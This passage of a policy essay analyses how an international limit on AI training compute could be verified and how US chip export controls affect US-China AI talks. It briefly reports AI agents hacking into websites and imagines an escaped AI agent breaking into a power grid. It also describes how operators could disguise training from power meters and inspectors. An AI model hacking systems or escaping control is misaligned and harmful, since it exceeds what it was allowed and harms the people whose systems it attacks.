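If the stock is large, the chance of detection depends heavily on the share of samples that contain evidence and hardly at all on the stock's size. If only 1% of samples contain evidence, 60 checks find some 45% of the time, and inspectors need about 300 checks to reach 95%. If 5% contain evidence but inspectors recognise only half of the forged transcripts, 60 checks succeed 78% of the time.

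A single training run may use much less than 1% of the world's chips. If inspectors want to catch it within T days, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to check in that time becomes

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (k / C) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of success, k is the number of chips that could finish the run in T days, C is the total number of chips and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The last bracket is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one snapshot, which is 95% over 30 days in Shavit's example.

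For a stock of 20 million H100s and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, k is about 3,900 if the chips run at full speed. A 90% chance of success requires about 12,600 checks a month, or 153,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 150 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 1,500 inspectors.

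The formula gives this assurance only for a run that reaches twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of the run does not prove a breach. Inspectors could allow for that by planning their checks around half the legal limit.

Sampling cannot detect chips at a hidden site. Those chips are missing from the list, so they have no chance of being selected, whether inspectors check 60 declared chips or 60,000. The 95% in the first calculation is only the chance of catching a breach among declared chips and does not measure whether the list is complete.

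### Power meters and network taps

Shavit's scheme needs chips with secure logging, which many existing chips lack. Inspectors could instead attach sensors to the power supply of chips already in use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle that the sensors could detect.

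Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on sensor to measure the current supplied to one H200 GPU. He recorded the current during permitted work (idling and running a trained model), then had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

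Kimpson tested the detector on one chip with a very small model, and did not test it against an operator who adapts to it. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It gave no extra false alarms and still recognised undisguised training, so a test run would not have exposed the fault.

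One meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a meter on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide training, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. If a real data centre behaved like the simulation, hiding a run this way would be risky and expensive. However, other machinery with a similar power cycle would also set off the meter.

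Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy needed for each operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured A100s and calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41% of that capacity. Further checks, including re-running the declared work, reduced the most that could be hidden to 5.9%. If these percentages held for 10,000 H100s, an operator could secretly perform 10^25 operations in about a month by hiding 41% of capacity, or in six and a half months by hiding 5.9%.

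Inspectors could also read counters that Nvidia chips already keep, such as temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that reading nine of them causes no measurable slowdown, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a classifier using such counters identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when the operator disguised them. The operator also controls the hardware that keeps the counters, so a determined government might falsify the readings.

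Another possibility is to record the traffic between chips using network taps, which are devices attached to the cables. The owner would later have to show that its declared work produced the same traffic. Baker and colleagues say some taps could be fitted to existing equipment, while the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a timed fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The design is schematic, so it has no measured error rate yet.

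### What is ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many ideal verification methods aren't technically feasible yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. The table shows the situation in late 2026, assuming both governments grant access.

| Method | Readiness | Main way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
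| Declarations and site visits | Works now | Leave a site off the list |
| Factory monitoring and a chip directory | Works now for new chips | Use older, smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Satellites and energy data | Works now for sites above about 10 megawatts | Build small sites or disguise the heat |
| Informants, interviews and intelligence | Works now, with uncertain results | Use a small, loyal team |
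| Power sensors | Needs development, but fits existing chips | Disguise the work or corrupt the reference recording |
| Network taps | Needs development; strongest versions need new hardware | Falsify the traffic or use a link without a tap |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Needs development | Forge the transcript |
| Logged snapshots | Needs chips with secure logging | Tamper with the logging or use exempt chips |

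If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they can have those chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. It requires no new technology, but it is far more disruptive than a good sensor because it stops all the permitted work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements. IAPS, which contributed to the report, says the report's technical and political assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. That is sensible for a treaty between rivals, because laboratory tests so far have mostly pitted verification methods against researchers using a few evasion techniques, not against a state intelligence service.

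Setting up an organisation to verify the limit could take longer than building the sensors. Ansari cites an estimate that institutions comparable to the nuclear ones might take "years or decades" to set up. Governments could shorten the wait by practising inspections before they agree on a limit.

### Secrets and distrust

A developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and some data centres do military work. Shavit therefore proposes that owners at first hand over only the fingerprints of their transcripts. Later they would load the full transcripts into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. Inspectors would run their tests there, and only the result would leave the cluster. If inspectors weren't welcome in a data centre, they could have its chips sent to a neutral site, with the storage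 removed.

Data centre locations are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though the information could have helped an attacker.

Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets one party run an approved program on another's data without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. Baker's group expects that attackers could break current versions, so those versions may be secure enough for companies that broadly trust each other but not for rival governments.

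Neither government would readily trust hardware from the other's companies. Beijing would suspect a back door in Nvidia's logging firmware, and Washington would suspect that Huawei had given Chinese users a way to turn the logging off. Published designs would help. According to Shavit, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, a shared, open security design. But someone still has to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design, and Baker's group lists how to do this as an open research problem.

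Tamper-evident hardware offers some protection after a chip leaves the factory. Most physical attacks on a chip's security damage the chip, and special packaging would make the damage easier to see. Anyone who altered chips would then risk detection if inspectors examined one of them. But these measures can't reveal a back door built into the chip from the start. Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem, provided both sides can examine them.

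### Small runs and computing after training

A cheater could divide a forbidden training run among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would use about 1 megawatt per site, well below what satellites reliably detect. Without communication delays, they would together reach 10^25 FLOP as quickly as one site with 10,000 H100s, though in practice slow connections would make them somewhat slower. If the sites were declared, inspectors could treat all the chips in the world as one stock, as in the sampling calculation above, regardless of which companies had contributed them. If the sites were hidden, only informants or a gap in the chip count might reveal them.

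Baker and colleagues limit their claims to computing jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months. Below that scale, inspectors would need more precise methods and might have to inspect ordinary computers. Any fixed limit weakens as chips and algorithms improve, so the researchers think verification can give governments time to prepare defences against new AI abilities but can't prevent access to them forever.

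A limit on training also would not cover how people use finished models. Shavit's snapshots could help, because a chip running a model also holds the model's weights in memory. Inspectors could match a snapshot's fingerprint to a declared model, then re-run the model to check some of its answers. This would work for large services on monitored chips. It would not detect someone running a stolen copy on a few consumer GPUs, and Shavit rejects monitoring personal computers to catch them.

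Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use, because the model's attempts at tasks look much like answers to customers. A reinforcement learning run may not have the steady cycle in power use that the data-centre power meter is designed to detect. The agreement would have to state whether the compute used for these attempts counts towards the limit, and inspectors would need the transcripts to add it up.

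### How the export controls affect the count

Advanced chips are easiest to count when nearly all of them come from a few factories whose governments cooperate. The export controls make counting harder by sending customers to Huawei, whose processors SMIC makes in China. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to avoid tracking through customs data, since a chip made and used in China never crosses a border.

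If Beijing let inspectors in, they could count chips at SMIC as well as they could in Taiwan. They would have to count finished chips, because a wafer count wouldn't show how many chips worked. If a factory claimed that 35% of its chips worked when the true share was 36%, it could hide almost 3% of its output. On Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026, that would be about 25,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks. To count chips made before they arrived, inspectors would have to rely on company records that no outsider had checked.

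The 2026 tests of sensors and counters also used Nvidia chips or simulated data. Inspectors would need to repeat the tests on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei would have to add secure logging to its own designs.

The controls on chipmaking machines help inspectors in some ways. Advanced factories are still too large and complex to build in secret, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and restrictions on equipment help keep it that way. While China depends on foreign lithography machines, outsiders can estimate its chipmaking capacity from the machines it has bought. Estimating capacity would become harder if the controls led China to build good machines of its own.

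The controls also give Chinese companies reasons to hide what inspectors would need to see. A full inventory of SMIC's machines and suppliers would show Washington what to restrict next, and a company that declared smuggled Blackwells would expose the people who had sold them. The two governments could agree that inspectors would report only the number of chips and keep the suppliers' names confidential. They could also promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a set date. Without such protection, the chips that the United States has tried hardest to keep out of China would be among the least likely to be declared.

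## Whether the controls bring an agreement nearer

Inspectors can count chips only after both governments have agreed to let them in. People who want such an agreement disagree about whether the American controls help. The controls might give Washington something to trade, or leave behind tools and habits that a treaty could use. The best-known critics, the consultant Paul Triolo and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, believe the controls destroy the trust a treaty needs and lead Beijing to see any limit on AI as a way to contain China.

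### Chips as something to trade

Chinese-linked companies applied for 3.4 million advanced chips in 2026, so a promise to license them should have some value in a negotiation. Dario Amodei described a broader bargain in a 2024 essay, in which democracies would use their lead in AI to win over other countries and isolate their adversaries until the adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Triolo quotes the passage in The Cairo Review and predicts a "rude awakening" for anyone who expects this to work.

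Beijing has reasons to discount an American offer. Chatham House calls recent US policy erratic, because the administration relaxed the rules on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. A promise from President Trump might not outlast his term, and Congress could override it sooner in the next defence bill. Chinese officials also seem to want the chips less than Chinese companies do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The offer will also lose value as Huawei's output grows.

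The two governments would also have trouble agreeing on who delivers first. Washington can stop issuing licences, but it can't take back a chip that has arrived in Shanghai, so it would want China to keep its side of the bargain first, while China would want the chips first. Rented computing suits a bargain better, because an operator in Malaysia or Norway can cut off a customer within minutes. If the United States ever trades access for a safety commitment, it would be more sensible to offer large licensed rentals than shipments.

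So far it has offered neither. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two governments discussed AI in September, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

### Why a leader might refuse

The controls are supposed to increase the American lead, and a government that expects to win has less reason to stop the race. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how this works. Suppose that racing is worth

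pV − rC

to a country, where V is the value of winning, p is the country's chance of winning, C is the cost of a catastrophe and r is the chance that the race causes one. A verified limit on both countries is worth S to each. Let V = 100, C = 200 and S = 40.

| Country | Racing, if r = 0.2 | Racing, if r = 0.3 | Verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival (p = 0.5) | 10 | −10 | 40 |
| Leader (p = 0.9) | 50 | 30 | 40 |
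| Follower (p = 0.1) | −30 | −50 | 40 |

If r is 0.2, two equal rivals would both choose the limit, since each gets 40 from it and only 10 from racing. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would get 50 from racing, so it refuses. If r rises to 0.3, racing is worth only 30 to the leader, and it accepts too. The leader changes its mind at r = 0.25. More generally, a country prefers the limit when

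p < (S + rC) / V

which works out at 0.8 when r is 0.2 and at 1 when r is 0.3. In the second case, even a country that was almost certain to win would take the limit.

Controls that work raise p for the United States and lower it for China. In this example, they make China want a limit more and the United States want it less. But they also make an unequal deal possible. With r at 0.2, the leader and the follower together get 20 from racing and 80 from the limit. If China gave up something worth 20, the United States would have 60 and China 20, and both would be better off than in the race. China could offer secure supplies of rare earths, or accept a limit that left American companies with far more chips. The argument for trading is most plausible here, but no leader in Beijing would want to sign another "unequal treaty" like those that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century,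 which Chinese schoolchildren still learn about.

The illustration assumes that each government knows its chances. In practice each might believe it has a 90% chance of winning, and then neither would accept. The illustration also treats r as fixed. If a longer lead allowed American developers to be more careful, as Amodei hopes, r might fall to 0.1. Racing would then be worth 70 to the leader, which would make an agreement less likely even though the world would be safer.

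American officials talk like the leader in the table. Trump, who thinks that whoever wins AI wins, said in November that the United States was ahead "by a lot", and Bessent said "we must stay ahead" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Trump also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the example's terms, he thinks p and V are high and r is low.

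Accidents could change the last of these. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that senior people in both countries became more worried after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, because the model can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Incidents like these probably do more to make a leader consider a limit than anything BIS does about chip exports.

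### What enforcement leaves behind

To enforce its rules, BIS has had to define a unit of computing power and decide how to add it up across linked data centres. Exporters and cloud companies are learning to check who uses their chips, and Nvidia has software that can roughly locate a chip. A compute treaty would need all of this in some form, and adapting a working system is easier than inventing one during negotiations.

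The system is accountable to the US government, however, and Chinese officials can't see its results. Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds, limits on queries to finished models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It warns that if countries act alone, each layer will become a national regime, and people will be able to evade the controls through gaps between jurisdictions. The US chip controls are already such a regime. Other governments could adopt BIS's definitions and Nvidia's location test fairly easily, but a treaty would need neutral people to administer them.

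The habits formed in enforcing export controls may carry over to verifying an agreement less well than the tools do. Enforcement officers get used to looking for front companies, whose owners get used to hiding. Even officials who favour talking to China can sound as if they are planning an intelligence operation. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that it helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to send a delegation that disclosed as little as possible. Arms inspectors collect much the same information, but under an agreement that both sides will provide it and receive it.

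### Trust and the fear of containment

Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that American policy has blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety, because no set of safeguards can work worldwide without China's government and companies. He also worries about the belief that the first country to build AI as capable as people will gain a decisive advantage. He warns that a government that believed this and thought its rival was about to win might attack the rival's data centres, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

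The Chinese response to American calls for a slowdown fits this account. In a September essay, Amodei asked the industry to pace its development and Washington to keep denying chips to China. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that China was meant to slow down while America kept its lead. The Business Times reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such calls for pacing as "fear-mongering". But the ministry might have said the same without any chip controls, since a country several months behind may not want to freeze the gap.

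The timing of events is evidence against the broadest form of Triolo's claim. BIS tightened its chip thresholds on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on the risks of frontier AI, and in mid-November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI. In February 2025, a month after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, China introduced a network of AI safety organisations at a closed meeting in Paris that Triolo attended.

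The controls therefore haven't stopped China from discussing AI safety. But none of these occasions required China to accept a cap or admit inspectors. That would take much more trust, so Triolo's argument could still hold for a treaty.

### What earlier controls offered the restricted side

The nearest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most NATO allies used it to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. They negotiated the lists of restricted goods in Paris under an informal "gentlemen's agreement". The Soviet Union had no say in the lists and got nothing in return.

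*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, finds that CoCom probably delayed Soviet military technology. The Pentagon official who ran the American controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. The lists of controlled goods also kept growing. A 1976 report to the Pentagon argued for controlling even commercial computers, because using them would increase the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded the controls and sold the Soviets milling machines that helped them make quieter submarine propellers. The study concludes that the embargo probably mattered less than the Soviet economy's inability to use the technology it obtained, a difficulty China does not have.

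CoCom did not prevent arms control. The propeller scandal broke in 1987, and in December of that year the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. This is good evidence that a country can sign a treaty with a government that is denying it technology. But CoCom restricted computers and machine tools while the treaties limited missiles, so Moscow could accept the missile limits even though it resented the export controls. A compute treaty would limit the same chips that Washington withholds, so Beijing would find it harder to treat the treaty and the export controls as separate issues.

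The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, CoCom's successor, gives some support to the idea that habits can outlast a policy of denial. It has 42 member countries, including Russia, and no named target. Members share information about arms and dual-use exports, and each decides for itself what to sell. But China is not a member, and Russia joined only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. According to the study, Russia has since obstructed updates to the control lists and used the shared information for intelligence.

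Nuclear controls offered the restricted countries much more than chip controls do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, the assurance that inspectors would visit their neighbours too, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Since 1992 its members have generally required a buyer without nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. China, once wary of the system, joined the treaty in 1992 and the suppliers' group in 2004.

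This is the best historical case for combining export controls with a treaty, because a country could get the goods by accepting inspection. A Chinese company has no equivalent way to get a Blackwell chip. The comparison also fails because the amount of uranium in a bomb changes slowly, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given model every year. The NPT let five countries, including China, keep their weapons, and China would hardly accept the lower rank in a new treaty of the same kind. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, which Washington is not going to offer Beijing.

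The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer parallel to a reciprocal limit on AI, and they came after the Soviets had caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, the Americans would have kept their weapons until inspections were in place. The Soviets wanted the weapons banned first and saw the plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly. They tested their own bomb in 1949. In the example above, the follower always wants an agreement more than the leader does, but Moscow expected to catch up and didn't trust the United States to keep its word.

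The first treaties to limit strategic weapons followed in 1972, when the two sides had roughly comparable missile forces. Each checked the other mainly by satellite. The INF Treaty added inspectors, some of them stationed permanently at the gate of a missile factory in the other country. It is also the best precedent for the trading argument. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate them away. When the first ones arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in 1985, and the treaty eventually eliminated the whole class of missiles on both sides. The deployment stopped the negotiations at first, but later gave the Americans missiles of their own to trade. To follow that example with AI, Washington would have to accept limits on American data centres as well as relax its restrictions on Chinese ones.

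| Case | What the restricted side got | Limits on the other side | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Nothing | None | Each member's customs and intelligence services |
| NPT with the suppliers' group | Civilian technology, inspections of neighbours and a promise of disarmament talks | A duty to negotiate, with no deadline | International inspectors |
| US-Soviet treaties | Limits on its rival's weapons | Comparable or equal | Satellites and, from the INF Treaty on, inspectors from both countries |
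| US chip controls | Licences for some older chips | None | BIS, exporters and data-centre operators |

Whether the United States and China are near parity in AI depends on the measure. Chinese companies own about a sixteenth as much computing power as the main American cloud companies, which suggests a clear American lead, but the best Chinese models are months behind, which suggests a closer rivalry. Missiles were also simpler to give up than AI chips, because they earned no money and a country with enough of them to deter an attack gained little from having more. AI chips are a source of income, and a lead in AI may help a country extend its lead.

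### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI. According to the Chinese government, its delegation took a stern position on American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American team's leaders, presented Anthropic's case for chip controls to the Senate a year later. Geneva is the clearest example of the controls becoming an issue in talks about AI safety, though nobody has shown that the controls caused the talks to stop.

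In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement provided no means of verification, but it was narrow and clear. Neither government withdrew it the next month, when BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and China retaliated.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow found in July that the governments had announced few details. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then led trade talks in New York on 20 September, where the two sides also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

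Official accounts differ on whether the New York meeting of 20 September 2026 was the first of a new series. On 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it the two sides' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent said in New York only that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue, and he was still describing it as new in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. But when the White House published the results of the Washington summit on 25 September, it said that the "next meeting" would take place by November, implying that one had already taken place. The New York meeting was therefore the first dialogue, held a few days before the two presidents formally established the series. The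 Chinese ministry did not count the Geneva talks, which belonged to an earlier process.

In Washington the presidents also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. These details would matter if, for example, an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it isn't clear how one government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

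The plans and proposals for the following round were modest, and none included a cap on computing power. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a common definition of a major risk and rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, would be a small reciprocal obligation and the first in this series of talks. Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

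UDN reported that the governments had set the next dialogue for 27 November. It is not publicly clear whether it took place.

### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the remote-access rule. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's Foreign Ministry named no mechanism for doing so (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

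The meeting's best-known result, an understanding that humans should take part in AI's military decisions, comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. It covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but its form is weaker and its meaning less clear. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are different things. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

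Checking such a promise would also be very hard, because an inspector who can count chips still can't tell from outside whether an officer considered a recommendation or simply approved it. The understanding may reduce the danger of an accidental war if both armed forces take it seriously, but it does little to prepare for a limit on AI training.

Trump also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He sounded more open after the summit. Frudd reports that he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may see a deal between the two leading powers as different from global regulation, which would leave room for a bilateral limit, but he has proposed no terms. Kyle Chan of the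 Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The two governments have talked about AI both after Washington loosened the controls and after it tightened them. They agreed to new talks four months after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, and they reached the military understanding in the same week as the remote-access rule. So changes in the controls don't seem to decide whether officials meet. The trade truce and the presidents' wish to get along probably matter more.

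The AI dialogue planned for 27 November, eleven days after the rule, is a small test. China has suspended talks with the United States in protest before. In July 2024 it halted discussions on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. If China put off the AI dialogue and blamed the chip rule, that would support Triolo's view. If officials met and began to define a reportable incident, it would be hard to argue that the controls rule out cooperation, although one meeting could not show that they are harmless.

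Chinese negotiators' demands would be more informative. If the controls are useful for bargaining, Beijing would probably propose a trade at some point, such as a list of its large data centres in return for licences to rent Blackwell chips abroad. If they have mainly destroyed trust, it would probably demand that Washington lift them before discussing any limit, and offer little in exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and either position could emerge there.

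The claim about tools is the easiest to test. Engineers from both countries could try the location check on a few hundred Nvidia and Huawei chips in a third country, publish the code, and give both governments the results. If Beijing accepted a method developed to catch smugglers, enforcement would have contributed something to an agreement. If it refused because of the method's origin, the same work would have to be redone under another name.

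The obstacle may also be in Washington, where a government that feels sure of winning would reject an equal limit even from a rival it trusted. Only an offer would show whether this is so. Beijing could propose an inspected cap on the largest training runs in both countries. Alternatively, Washington could propose the cap, first while keeping its export controls and then with the controls open to negotiation. If China rejected the first offer and accepted the second, the controls would have been both an obstacle to an agreement and something Washington could trade for one.
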